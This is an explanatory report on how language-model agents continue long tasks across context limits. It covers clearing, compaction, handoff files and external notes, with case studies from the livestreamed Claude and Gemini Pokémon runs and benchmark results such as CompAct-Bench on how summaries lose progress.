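# Long-Running Language-Model Agents Across Context Resets, Compaction and External Notes

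## How an agent continues after its context runs out

A language-model agent is a program that works on a task by repeatedly calling a language model and carrying out the actions specified in the model's output, such as running a command, editing a file or pressing a button in a game. The context window is the maximum amount of text, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words), that the model can process in one call. A long task, such as rewriting a large program or playing a video game to the end, produces far more text than fits in this window. The software around the model therefore shortens the record as it grows, and the agent continues from a summary, its saved notes and the changes it has already made in the world.

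This arrangement lets agents work for days, but typical failures include redoing finished work, acting on false notes the agent wrote earlier, ignoring accurate ones, and breaking rules that the user stated at the start but a summary left out. These mistakes may show that models have a poor understanding of their own memory. But a bad summary, a badly built program around the model, or the difficulty of guessing what will matter later would produce many of the same mistakes. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing what text was in the model's context at each step.

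### The agent loop

A language model stores nothing between calls. Its weights, the numbers that training fixed, stay the same throughout a task, and each call turns one sequence of tokens into another. Continuity comes from the harness, the program around the model that feeds it input, runs its tool calls and manages its context. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Every request is stateless, meaning that the server relies on no stored copy of the conversation, so the harness sends the whole history again each time. One pass through the loop has four steps:

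1. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the definitions of the available tools and the user's message.
2. The model produces reasoning and then either a final answer or a tool call, for example a request to read a file.
3. The harness runs the tool.
4. The harness appends the model's output and the tool's result to the prompt and calls the model again.

An agent calls a model in a loop that ends when the model's output contains no tool call. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) writes the record as a set I, which becomes I ∪ {R} ∪ E after each pass, where R is the model's response and E the tool results. In the paper's example, a user asks Codex to fix an error in a file. The model reads the file, finds the fault on line 42, patches it and runs the tests, whose output is so long that the record no longer fits in the context window. If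 the next call omits the test output, the agent lacks the details of what still fails, and if it omits the decision about the fix, the agent may work out the same fix again.

Everything in the request takes up room in the context window: instructions, tool definitions, images, tool results, and the model's own output and reasoning. Tool results usually take up the most room. In *Context engineering*, a worked guide from Anthropic, Isabella He (2026) had an agent read eight review articles of about 41,000 tokens each and compare them. The first call used 1,058 tokens, the call after four articles used 166,043, and the last used 335,279. About 96% of the final total was text from articles the agent had already taken notes on. With a 200,000-token window, the run would have stopped after three calls, because the server rejects an input longer than the window. Providers cache the unchanged beginning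 of a prompt to save computation, but cached tokens still take up room in the window.

Harnesses start compaction before the window is full because the call that writes a summary must fit both the old history and the new summary into the window. In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, the default trigger is 90% of the window, according to the institute's *Compaction*. Tirmazi and colleagues give 95% as a typical figure.

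### Clearing

Clearing deletes old parts of the history without summarising them. The harness keeps the most recent tool results and replaces each older one with a short placeholder. The user's messages, the model's text and the record of each tool call stay word for word, so the model can still tell that it made a call after the result is gone from the context.

Clearing takes almost no compute because it needs no model call. In a demonstration with three articles, Isabella He cleared two and cut the message list from about 128,740 tokens to 43,060. The agent can recover a cleared file by reading it again if nobody has changed it, but it cannot recover the results of a test run on code it has since edited, or a game screen that has passed. The guide's claim that the method is lossless because the agent can run the tool again is therefore true only of some results. Some harnesses also clear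 the model's old reasoning, an option in Anthropic's *Context editing*, and no tool call can recover that reasoning.

Truncation is a cruder method in which the harness drops the oldest messages whole. By default, Inspect's version keeps 80% of the conversation, along with the standing instructions and the original input.

### Compaction

Compaction shortens the accumulated history, usually by having the model summarise it, so that the agent can continue. When the token count crosses a set threshold, the harness sends the model the history with an instruction to summarise it before making the next request. Anthropic's default instruction is to write down anything helpful for continuing the task, including its state, the next steps and what the model has learned. The harness then replaces the history with the summary and resumes the loop.

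Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, a set of tests for this step, give it a compact notation, which in simplified form is

M = C(H; r)

Here H is the history, C the compactor (the model that writes the summary), M the summary, and r the target retention ratio, the length of M divided by the length of H. Their main tests set r at 10%, but compaction can keep far less in practice. When He turned compaction on for the eight-article task, a history of roughly 330,000 tokens was reduced to a 2,783-token summary, a ratio below 1%.

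The standing instructions and tool definitions survive word for word because the harness sends them with every call. Designs differ in what else they keep. Inspect also keeps the original input messages. After a compaction, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, re-reads up to five of the most recently modified files, but restores only the path of any file over 5,000 tokens. Developers who use Anthropic's compaction service can keep the last few turns verbatim, as Anthropic's *Compaction overview* explains. Everything else that survives is rewritten. In the version that He describes, this includes the user's messages and any earlier summary.

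Summarizing mostly loses exact wording, the order of events and minor figures. A keyword search of one run's summary for six details from the articles found three central facts, such as the lifespan of a laboratory worm, but none of the three numbers from appendix tables. One run is only an illustration, but the result fits the method, in which the model keeps what looks important when it writes the summary. Outsiders cannot run this check on OpenAI's current service because, as Bolin notes, the compacted history includes an encrypted item that only the server can decode.

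The compactor has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what the next step will need. Tirmazi and colleagues model this as a problem in communication theory. Alice holds the history and sends Bob one message of limited length, without knowing what question he will receive about it, and Bob cannot write back. They prove that the smallest summary from which a model can answer a given set of questions, at a given error rate, is exactly as long as the shortest message that would serve Bob, so no prompt or model can beat that limit. They also prove that for some sets of questions, a freely written summary can be shorter than any selection of original items, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. Summarising therefore has an advantage in principle over clearing and truncation, though a real model's summary may not achieve it.

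Most harnesses keep the full transcript on disk, but the agent no longer works from it because summarising it afresh at every step would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that turning 800,000 tokens of history into a 100,000-token summary with Claude Fable 5 costs $13 and takes more than 26 minutes. Each later compaction therefore starts from the previous summary plus what has happened since. A detail that one summary omits will also be missing from the next, unless the agent comes across it again.

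### A context reset with a handoff file

A context reset discards the whole conversation and starts a fresh context with only the task and whatever was saved for it. Shortly before the reset, the agent writes a handoff file describing the state of the work and the next steps. The harness then clears the context, gives the model the original task again and has it read the file. The task, the handoff file and any other saved files carry over unchanged, but the handoff file itself rewrites the history, much like a summary. The reset also removes the last few exchanges, which some forms of compaction preserve.

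According to an Anthropic engineering post, a reset gives the model a clean start, but the handoff file must contain enough information to continue the work, and the extra steps add tokens, delay and complexity. Anthropic's engineers found resets essential with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up early as it neared its own estimate of its context limit. With Claude Opus 4.5, they dropped resets and relied on compaction alone.

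Here, an instance is the model working within one stretch of context, between two resets or compactions. Successive instances have identical weights and differ only in the text in their context. The later instance has no separate memory to check that text against.

### Where information can survive

Information that an agent needs later can be in four places.

**The model's weights** hold what the model learned in training, such as the grammar of a programming language or the plot of a well-known game. They survive every reset, but they don't store anything that happens during the task.

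**The current context** holds the instructions, the recent history and any summary. Information that exists only in the context is called context-resident state, and the agent loses it if the next summary or note omits it. In a web search, for example, the web keeps no record of the candidates the agent has ruled out.

**External notes**, such as handoff files, are text that the agent writes to storage outside its context and can read later. Anthropic's *Memory tool* provides a directory of files that the model can create, read, change and delete, and Inspect warns the model to save important points before a compaction. Notes avoid the repeated rewriting that summaries undergo, but they help only if the agent writes down the right information beforehand and reads it afterwards. The Pokémon-playing agents, which used various note systems, did this with mixed success.

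**The environment** is the world the agent acts on. Edited code stays edited and a saved game stays saved even if a summary omits them, so an agent can often recover its progress by inspecting the environment. But Chen, Chen and colleagues point out that the environment preserves the effects of past actions, but not the decisions behind them, the alternatives the agent rejected or the steps it still had to take.

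### How often the context runs out

If an agent has a 200,000-token context window, compacts its history when the window is 90% full, and adds 2,000 tokens per turn, the first compaction comes after 180,000 / 2,000 = 90 turns, ignoring the standing instructions. If each summary takes up 5,000 tokens, later compactions come about every (180,000 − 5,000) / 2,000 = 87.5 turns. A run of 35,000 turns would therefore include about 400 compactions.

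Small losses add up over such a chain. Suppose each summary has a 99% chance of keeping a particular fact that is written down nowhere else. After 400 summaries, the chance that the fact is still there is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 2%. Real losses are less even, since a model tends to keep the main goal every time and drop a minor detail right away. Still, a compactor that looks reliable in a single trial can preserve information poorly over a month of work.

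### Why a larger window only postpones the problem

Context windows have grown. Anthropic's current documentation, in *Context windows*, lists one million tokens for its recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5, and 200,000 for older ones. In the example above, with a million-token window and the same 90% trigger, the first compaction would come at turn 450, and the total number of compactions would fall from about 400 to 78. Many tasks would then finish without compaction, but a long enough task would still fill the window.

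Models also tend to become less accurate as their context grows, even before it reaches the limit and even when all the relevant information is present. Engineers call this context rot. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites reported drops of between 13.9% and 85%. Those figures come from experiments published in 2025, so the drops may differ in size for the newest models, but Anthropic still warns in its current documentation that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count rises. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, by Anthropic's engineers, describes the decline as gradual and offers two reasons for it. A model of the usual design relates every token to every other, so a context five times as long contains 25 times as many pairs, and training data contains fewer long sequences than short ones.

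When Anthropic made million-token context windows generally available for two of its models, it said in *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* that lossy summarisation and clearing were no longer needed. As evidence, it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% on MRCR v2, which tests whether a model can pick out the right item among similar ones in a very long text. This was the best result among leading models at that context length. However, the company's current documentation recommends compaction as the main strategy for long-running agents.

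Many developers therefore compact long before the context window is full. Chen, Pan and colleagues report that Anthropic advises compacting at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some workloads and at 50,000 to 100,000 for more complex ones. Isabella He reported in March 2026 that Anthropic's service compacted by default at 150,000 tokens, or 15% of a million-token window. At that setting, the 35,000-step run would need about 480 compactions, more than with the smaller window and a trigger at 90%.

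## The public Pokémon runs and their memory systems

Since early 2025, developers have livestreamed language-model agents playing Pokémon on Twitch. In these role-playing games, the player explores a large map, catches and trains creatures, wins badges from gym leaders and then beats a champion. A person can finish one of the early games in about 26 hours. An agent needs thousands or tens of thousands of model calls, so it plays most of the game from summaries and notes. David Hershey of Anthropic, who runs Claude Plays Pokémon, told Engadget in *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay* (2025) that he built it to learn how Claude handles very long tasks. The streams show the model's reasoning beside the game, so viewers can see what it does after its history is summarized.

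### Claude's harness

When the stream began in February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet played Pokémon Red with a 200,000-token context window and three tools:

- a button tool, which sent key presses to the emulator running the game
- a navigator, which walked the character to any reachable coordinates on the visible screen
- an editor for the knowledge base, a set of external notes with sections for current status, progress, objectives and inventory

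After each move, the harness returned a screenshot with a coordinate grid and marks on the walkable tiles. It added text from the game's memory, including the character's location, money, badges and items, and the health of each Pokémon. Claude therefore did not need to remember these facts, but it did need to remember where it had already searched, what other characters had told it and what it was trying to do.

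The harness put the whole knowledge base into every prompt. When the history passed a set number of turns, Claude summarized it, and the harness cleared it and started the new context with the summary. A separate copy of the model, called Critic Claude, then reviewed the knowledge base for contradictions, outdated entries and gaps, and sent its comments to the copy playing the game.

Hershey deliberately kept the design simple, saying that he tried not to "hyper engineer" it (Bradshaw, 2025, *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*). For later runs, he removed the critic and much of the general advice in the prompt, and lifted limits on memory files and button presses.

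### Gemini's harness

Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no ties to Google, built Gemini Plays Pokémon and documented it in *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025). Google also describes it in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), its technical report on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro played Pokémon Blue, which is nearly identical to Red. It too received screenshots with a grid and data from the game's memory, but the harness gave it much more help:

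- A text map recorded every tile the character had explored, with its type (such as water or grass), any exit to another map and a count of visits. Unexplored tiles stayed hidden.
- About every 100 turns, a summary replaced the recent messages. The summaries accumulated in the context, and every 1,000 turns the agent compressed them again.
- Gemini maintained a primary, a secondary and a tertiary goal, along with further ones for matters such as exploration and contingency plans.
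- Every 25 turns, a separate copy of the model called Guidance Gemini criticised recent play, pointed out hallucinations and suggested what to do next. Its suggestions came from its training data, and Zhang warns that they were often wrong.
- Two specialised helpers, also copies of Gemini, planned routes and solved boulder puzzles.

The most important difference for memory is who recorded the places the agent had visited. Claude had to write them down itself, so its record could omit or distort things. Ordinary software built Gemini's map, adding each explored tile automatically and never losing it to summarisation. But Gemini had no free-form notes in the two Blue runs, and in June 2025 Zhang still listed letting it "write down notes for important stuff" as a possible improvement.

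The navigation tools also affected how much each agent had to remember. Claude's navigator reached only as far as the edge of the screen, while Gemini's route planner could cross half a map of explored tiles at once. A commenter on Bradshaw's comparison pointed out that longer-range navigation helps an agent stay coherent, because one that spends all day in a maze may no longer have its original plan in context when it gets out.

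*Gemini 2.5* also reports that when the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of forming new plans. Google calls the evidence anecdotal, but it suggests that an agent can repeat itself even with its full history in context. Repetition alone therefore doesn't prove that a summary lost information.

### The runs from 2025 to 2026

| Model | Game and period | Result | Reported length |
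|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Red, from February 2025 | Three badges | About 35,000 actions in Anthropic's own run; over 200,000 on the stream |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first run | Blue, March to May 2025 | Finished | 813 hours, about 106,500 actions |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, second run | Blue, from May 2025 | Finished | 406.5 hours, 36,801 actions |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Crystal, late 2025 | Finished | 17 days |
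| GPT-5.1 | Crystal, late 2025 | Finished | 108 hours, 9,454 steps |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Red, from late 2025 | Stuck in Victory Road | Over 230,000 steps |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Red, early 2026 | Stuck in Victory Road | About 30,000 steps to get there |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Red, to May 2026 | Finished | Steps allow more button presses than before |
| Claude Fable 5 | FireRed, June 2026 | Finished | Not published |

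Zhang changed the Gemini harness during the first run whenever the agent ran into trouble. For example, he added the boulder helper after Gemini solved two of the four puzzles in Victory Road, the cave before the final battles, but made slow progress on the others. He finalized the harness before the second run, which used a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. At one summary per 100 actions, the first run would have produced about 1,065 summaries and the second about 368. Across many summaries, the agent kept pursuing goals that took many steps, such as finding a particular move, catching a creature that could learn it and then teaching the creature the move.

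Claude's progress was slower. The four models that followed Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the stream, from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5, got no further in the story than it had. Claude Opus 4.5 won all eight badges, after long delays in the Silph Co. office building and in a mansion with switch-operated barriers. The mansion alone took 112,000 steps. Its notes sometimes worked well over very long stretches. Before the mansion, Opus 4.5 had left a wildlife park without an item it would need for Victory Road. More than 100,000 steps later, it went back and used its notes to find the item quickly.

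In Victory Road, the player has to push boulders onto floor switches. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both got stuck there, though Opus 4.6 had arrived in about an eighth as many steps. Opus 4.7 recognised the switches and finished the game in May 2026. Hershey had given it two more tools, one to zoom in on part of the screen and one to save screenshots as visual notes. At least once, Opus 4.7 used a saved screenshot to correct itself after mistaking a Pokémon Center, where creatures heal, for a shop. It was also lucky to have thrown away the item that teaches the move Dig. Earlier Claude models had used Dig to leave caves when stuck, which reset the puzzles they had partly solved.

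In *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*, Zhang describes running the two models against each other on Pokémon Crystal, which is longer than Red or Blue and has 16 badges. His later harnesses let the model write its own tools, define its own helpers and edit a notepad. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with "Operation Zombie Phoenix"*, Gemini 3 Pro finished in 17 days using 1.88 billion tokens, without losing a battle, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had only four badges. Aigazine reports that both models finished, Gemini 3 Pro in 24,178 turns and Gemini 2.5 Pro in about 42,108, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

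Gemini no longer needs Zhang's original tools to finish a Pokémon game. Around March 2026, a Gemini model beat Pokémon Blue with a harness comparable to Claude's, without the automatic map, the two ready-made helpers or the data on walkable tiles. The model could still write Python scripts to plan its routes.

### Claude Fable 5 with screenshots and notes

In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, from raw screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or additional game data. Anthropic also tested external notes more directly by having Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 play Slay the Spire, a card game, with files they could write to and read later. Access to the files improved Fable 5's performance three times more than Opus 4.8's. Better use of notes seems to account for part of Fable 5's advantage on long tasks, although the announcement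 doesn't give the underlying scores.

Anthropic published no harness code, step count, cost or number of attempts for the FireRed run. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased on the Fable 5 launch page*, Hu (2026) therefore built a public harness of about 800 lines and tested the opening of the game. Each turn, Fable 5 received one screenshot and its own notes. It had one tool for pressing buttons and another for overwriting the notes. Every 20 turns, the model wrote a summary that replaced the whole history, including the images. The harness did not summarize the notes and included them verbatim in every prompt.

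Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. By the 2,000-turn limit, it had gone through about 100 compactions and was heading to the next town. Early on, it found that the character can jump down ledges but can't climb them, and wrote this in its notes. Each update replaces the entire notepad, so the model had to copy the rule whenever it rewrote its notes. The rule survived dozens of compactions, and the model didn't get stuck on a ledge again.

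### Poor vision can look like poor memory

An agent that keeps walking into the same wall may have lost its record of the last attempt, or it may be unable to recognise the wall. The first Claude models struggled to identify doors, buildings and their own character on the screen. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 spent a long time pushing boulders in Victory Road because they didn't recognise the switches as their targets. Some viewers argue that vision was only part of the problem, since Opus 4.6 sometimes noticed that a switch tile looked odd but dismissed it as decoration. It also once deleted a useful note on what a switch looks like. Vision, reasoning and memory all contributed to the delay, and we can't tell from the number of steps how much each contributed.

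The Gemini runs depended less on vision. *Gemini 2.5* reports that the agent played about as well from text alone when Zhang removed all images from the context for part of the game. But data from the harness can also be incomplete. In Crystal's eighth gym, Gemini 3 Pro got caught in a long loop because its data didn't show which boulders had already fallen. It escaped by checking the screenshot. A viewer might have thought the agent had forgotten what it had done.

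### Memorised walkthroughs can hide memory loss

The early Pokémon games are among the most thoroughly documented games, and models learn from guides to them in training. If an agent's notes omit the next destination, the model can often recall it from training, so a bad summary may do little visible damage. This knowledge can also mislead an agent, as when Gemini searched for an item that exists only in the remake. For the second Blue run, Zhang told Gemini to play as if it were new to the game, which seems to have prevented some of these errors.

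Hu found clear signs of memorised knowledge in the FireRed logs. At turn 78, Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it had to collect "Oak's Parcel" in the next city, 141 turns before the game introduced the item. The prompt had told the model not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon, which could influence how it used that knowledge but couldn't remove it from the weights.

In a follow-up, *The Brave Wanderer* (2026), Hu tested the same model and harness on *Pokémon Team Rocket Edition*, a fan-made game. The model could hardly have memorised it, because its Spanish creators released it in January 2026. As in the FireRed run, Hu used a Chinese translation and ended the run after 2,000 turns.

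| Measure | FireRed | Team Rocket Edition |
|---|---|---|
| Progress, in human playing time | 2.5–3 hours | 40–60 minutes |
| Times the model wrote "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
| Records of repeated dialogue | 6 | 34 |
| Output tokens | 513,000 | 921,000 |
| Updates to the notes | 68 | 66 |
| Compactions | 100 | 99 |

Fable 5 made about a third as much progress in the unfamiliar game as in FireRed, although it updated its notes and compacted its history about as often. This suggests that it relied heavily on memorised knowledge in FireRed, but Hu acknowledges that the new game also has harder maps and that each game was run only once. The update counts also don't measure whether the notes contained the right information.

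One episode suggests that they didn't. At turn 456, Fable 5 stood in front of a building it described as similar to a Pokémon Center, and walked on. At turn 1,570, it received a quest and noted that the person it needed was in the Pokémon Center on that island. It then went back to its starting base, and near the end of the run its notes still contained only a guess about how to reach the building. Hu concludes that the bottleneck was turning images into a map, not memory. But about 55 compactions separated the sighting from the quest, and each one had discarded the images. The agent could have used the sighting only if its summaries or notes had kept the location. This looks like an omission from those records, though better spatial understanding might have led the model to record the building.

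Hu's other two tests fit the explanation less well. In *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* (2026), the model played Sapphire, another well-documented game, faster than it had played FireRed. In Crystal, it failed three times to cross the first route, in 763 turns. Hu says this is because the model remembers Crystal's region only in outline. However, Hu also restarted the game during the Crystal test, which erased the game progress but kept the notes, so some of the notes may no longer have matched the game.

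### Harness changes and incompatible counts

When a new model gets further than an old one, its harness has often changed too. Opus 4.7 had new tools, and nobody has reported a full run of Opus 4.6 with the same ones. Zhang also helped Gemini during his first run by telling it that it had to talk to one character twice to get a key. Bradshaw reports that Zhang also tried telling it to stay on one floor of a maze, but it didn't follow the instruction. Zhang asked people not to treat his project as a benchmark and said that Claude and Gemini can't be compared directly.

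Changing only the harness, or only the model, shows that both matter. *Research Notes* (2025) describes an experiment that ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on Hershey's basic harness, and concludes that performance depends heavily on the tools around the model. According to Bradshaw, models from all three companies struggled to leave the game's first room without a refined harness. But Google found large differences between Gemini models that used the same harness, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed to find even simple routes.

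Step counts are hard to compare because a step can contain one button press or many. Opus 4.7 could queue longer sequences than its predecessors, so it might have used fewer steps than Opus 4.6 while pressing more buttons. The hours a run takes also depend on how fast the model responds. Between Gemini's two Blue runs, the time fell by half but the number of actions fell by almost two thirds. Neither figure measures how much work the agent repeated because it had lost a record.

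### The PokéAgent Challenge

*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) introduces a standard test meant to fix some of these problems. Agents play Pokémon Emerald up to the first gym and are scored on how many set milestones they reach and how long they take. The benchmark describes each harness by what it shows the model about the game, its tools, its memory, the feedback it gives and any additional training of the model. Researchers can therefore change the model while keeping the harness the same.

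Karten and colleagues ran five leading models in the same harness, which included automatic compaction, a route-finding program and helpers for battles, puzzles and checking objectives. Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest, averaging about 2 hours 24 minutes, compared with 1 hour 22 minutes for an average human player. They also tested the harnesses of three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, and found that these struggled to stay coherent over thousands of decisions. This suggests that a memory system that works for code may not work for a game, where finished work often leaves less of a written record than it does in code.

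However, the benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of memory. The five models used the same memory system, and the coding harnesses differed in tools and feedback as well as memory. Measuring the effect of summaries or notes would require changing only those and keeping the model, tools and game the same.

Its repeated runs do show how much luck matters. With the same harness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached every milestone each time but took anywhere from 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes. Full games leave more room for luck. Gemini once failed a section of Blue because its inventory was full when it needed to pick up an item. Bradshaw estimated in 2025 that a rigorous comparison would require at least ten complete playthroughs and perhaps a year, by which time newer models would have replaced the ones being tested.

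## Lost progress and repeated work

When a summary or note leaves out something the agent needs later, the agent usually repeats work. It may search again for a page it had already found, reread a file it had already understood, or retry a fix that had already failed. Better summaries can prevent some of these omissions, but others occur because a short text can't hold everything.

### Why some loss is unavoidable

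Chai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KVMEM*, which describes a way of storing old context on disk instead of summarising it, explain the problem with a short argument. Let H₁ and H₂ be two different histories and let C be the compactor. Because the compactor discards information, two histories can produce the same summary:

C(H₁) = C(H₂), although H₁ ≠ H₂

If two histories produce the same summary but have different right next steps, an agent that sees only the summary can't be right in both cases.

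Suppose a coding agent has two possible fixes for a bug, A and B. It tries one, the tests fail, and its context is replaced with a summary that reads "One fix failed, one left to try." The summary is the same whichever fix failed, so the model next chooses A with the same probability p in either case. It picks the untried fix with probability 1 − p if A has failed and p if B has failed. If the two cases are equally likely, it picks the untried fix half the time whatever p is, and a more capable model would do no better.

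A careful compactor would have included the failed fix, but a summary of limited length can't include everything. *You don't need long context* (2026) describes an agent that tosses coins and may later have to report any one result. A summary of n bits can distinguish at most 2ⁿ of the 2ᵏ possible sequences of k tosses, so when k is larger than n, some sequences must share a summary and the agent can't always recover the result it needs. The paper treats this as a special case and concludes that agents can complete long tasks without keeping the whole history in context.

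The argument also depends on the agent having nothing but the summary. The coding agent might find traces of the failed fix in its files, or in the transcript if the harness keeps a searchable one. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) therefore calls compaction reversible when the raw record stays available and irreversible when a summary overwrites it. Even when the record is available, the agent has to suspect that something is missing before it will look.

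### What *Context Compaction Theory* proves and assumes

Tirmazi and colleagues calculate how long a summary must be. Their main theorem, that the smallest sufficient summary is as long as the shortest message Alice could send Bob, rests on several assumptions:

- The agent compacts once, which is the best case because each later compaction can only discard more.
- The compactor doesn't know which question will come, though it may know which ones are possible or likely. The theorem doesn't cover questions chosen by someone who has already read the summary.
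- The reader has no files, tools or transcript to consult.
- The theorem counts information and ignores computation, so a real model may be unable to reach the minimum length.

For some questions, the shortest summary that always gives the right answer is nearly as long as the original. Suppose an agent records the outside packages a program depends on, and a user may later ask whether any of them appears on a list of packages with known security flaws. The user could name any package, so the summary has to identify the whole set. With 500 packages, each identified by a 64-bit code, storing the set outright takes 32,000 bits, and a summary that is always right needs at least about 27,500.

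Tirmazi and colleagues also tested a real compactor. They put 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens, into the context of Claude Opus 4.8 and had Anthropic's compaction service summarise it. They told the service that the summary would be used only to answer whether a given address was on the list. They then asked 200 such questions, half of them about listed addresses. In three trials, the model answered 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5% of the questions wrongly, no better than guessing. With the whole list in context, it answered 2% wrongly.

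The summaries were about 14,000 bits long. By the paper's formula, any method limited to that length would get at least 26% of the questions wrong, and a Bloom filter, a standard data structure for such lists, would get about a third wrong. Roughly half of the error was therefore unavoidable at that length. The rest arose because the model wrote a description of the kinds of addresses on the list. The result covers one model, one compaction service and one kind of question. An agent that had saved the list to a file could have searched it.

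### Summaries of the same history differ

Chance also partly determines what a summary omits. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), Cim, Topcu and colleagues had four open models summarise the same history ten times with the same instructions. The standard deviation of the summaries' length was 20–34% of the mean for histories of 4,000 tokens, depending on the model, and 43–172% for histories of 96,000 tokens. The content also varied more for the longer histories, with the average similarity in meaning between pairs of summaries falling from 0.65–0.83 to 0.47–0.62, where 1 means identical.

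The average summary also only tripled in length as the input grew 48-fold, from 2,000 to 96,000 tokens, and asking for a very detailed summary hardly changed this. The models were fairly small, the largest having 120 billion parameters, so frontier models may be more consistent. But the result means that an agent can lose a fact in one run and keep it in the next, with the same model, prompt and history.

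### How CompAct-Bench measures the damage

CompAct-Bench, from November 2026, tests whether an agent can finish its work from a summary. Chen and colleagues ran an agent three times on each candidate task and kept only the tasks it solved every time. This left 200: 79 questions that require searching the web, 96 repairs to real software, and 25 workspace tasks that involve many files and tools. Each test then had four steps:

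1. The researchers took one successful run and cut it after 25%, 50% or 75% of its actions. Each task had one cut.
2. The model under test summarised everything before the cut in about 10% of the original characters. The task instructions stayed word for word.
3. For coding and workspace tasks, the researchers restored the environment to its state at the cut by repeating the earlier actions. The web needed no restoring.
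4. The original agent continued from the summary, with no more actions than the successful run had still needed.

Only the compactor changed between tests. Claude Opus 4.8 always continued the search and coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 Codex always continued the workspace tasks. Each of twelve compactors wrote one final summary per task, and the agent continued from that summary three times.

The agent succeeded 56.7% of the time on average. It did best with summaries from Claude Opus 5, succeeding 68.5% of the time, followed by Gemini 3.8 Flash at 65.5%. With the weakest compactor, it succeeded 46.0% of the time. With Opus 5's summaries, the agent succeeded on 81.2% of the coding tasks, 62.0% of the searches and 40.0% of the workspace tasks.

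The drop from three successes out of three to 56.7% probably overstates how much the summaries hurt performance. Even with its full history, an agent that solved a task three times may fail on the fourth try or need a few more actions than the run that set the limit. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the agent succeeds with its full history under the same limit, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Comparisons between compactors are more reliable because all of them were tested under the same limit.

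The test also gave the compactors more help with length than a normal harness does, calling each model up to 30 times per summary to get close to the 10% target. Only the final summary from each model was tested, so the results don't show how much a second attempt would have differed.

### Where the progress is stored

Later cuts lowered success in search, from 52.9% at the earliest cut to 34.6% at the latest, but raised it in coding, from 64.0% to 86.1%. The history to be summarised grew in both, from 8,200 to 29,300 tokens in search and from 2,300 to 5,500 in coding, so its growth alone can't explain the difference.

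To find the cause, Chen and colleagues had the agent continue without the history or a summary. For coding tasks, they tried this with both the original code and the code as it stood when the history was cut.

| What the agent had | Cut at 25% | Cut at 50% | Cut at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search: task only | 26.9% | 15.4% | 7.4% |
| Search: task and summary | 52.9% | 42.6% | 34.6% |
| Coding: task and original code | 48.5% | 35.5% | 15.6% |
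| Coding: task and code at the cut | 66.7% | 58.1% | 71.9% |
| Coding: task, code at the cut and summary | 64.0% | 72.7% | 86.1% |

At the latest cut, the partly finished code, without any record of how the agent had produced it, raised success from 15.6% to 71.9%. The summary added another 14 points. At the earliest cut, the summary made no clear difference, since the agent could quickly work out again most of what it had learned.

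In search, by contrast, all of the agent's progress is held in its context. The summary added 26 to 27 points wherever the context was cut, which suggests that summaries didn't become less useful as the run went on. Success fell with later cuts because the agent had more progress to lose and fewer actions left to recover it.

Coding progress seems more likely to survive a cut once the agent has written it into the code. When the agent had edited a file before the cut, it later succeeded 86.9% of the time, compared with 53.0% when it hadn't. The share of tasks with such an edit rose from 30% at the earliest cut to 88% at the latest. This is only a correlation, and tasks with early edits may have been easier or closer to completion, but it is consistent with the experiment with the restored code.

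The same pattern can make compaction look harmless. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) argues that in many long benchmarks the goal is fixed and progress stays on disk, so the agent can recover most of what a summary drops, except rules recorded nowhere else.

### From an omission to an exhausted budget

Chen and colleagues traced the failures by having GPT-5.6-Sol list what the agent needed to know at each cut and compare every summary with the list. The model listed an average of 28 items per task. The summaries preserved 69.1% of the items, omitted 25.3% and distorted 5.6%. In a separate step, the model read the continuations without seeing the summaries and marked where the agent repeated finished work. The researchers checked a sample of these labels by hand.

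Among failed continuations, repeated work was 18.2 percentage points more common when the summary omitted an important fact, piece of evidence or identifier. It was 13.8 points more common when the summary gave a wrong or incomplete account of what was finished and what remained. The agent usually tried to recover what it had lost. In each type of task, more than nine in ten failures ended with the agent running out of actions.

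These figures cover only failed runs, so they don't show how often an omission does no harm. Critical omissions were about as common in failures that ended early (47.8%) as in those that ran out of actions (48.8%), so the statistics link omissions more clearly to repeated work than to running out of actions. Individual cases show how an omission can lead a run to use up its actions.

One search task asked for the name of a yacht that a seabird had attacked in 2014. The answer, *Seeker 1*, had appeared twice in the search results, but among spam pages that the agent had rightly warned itself about. Nine of the twelve summaries omitted the name, and the other three grouped it with the spam. No continuation searched for the name. Each used its three remaining actions on general searches, and some ran out just as the genuine source turned up. The compactors' mistake was understandable, because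 the name looked like noise when they wrote the summaries.

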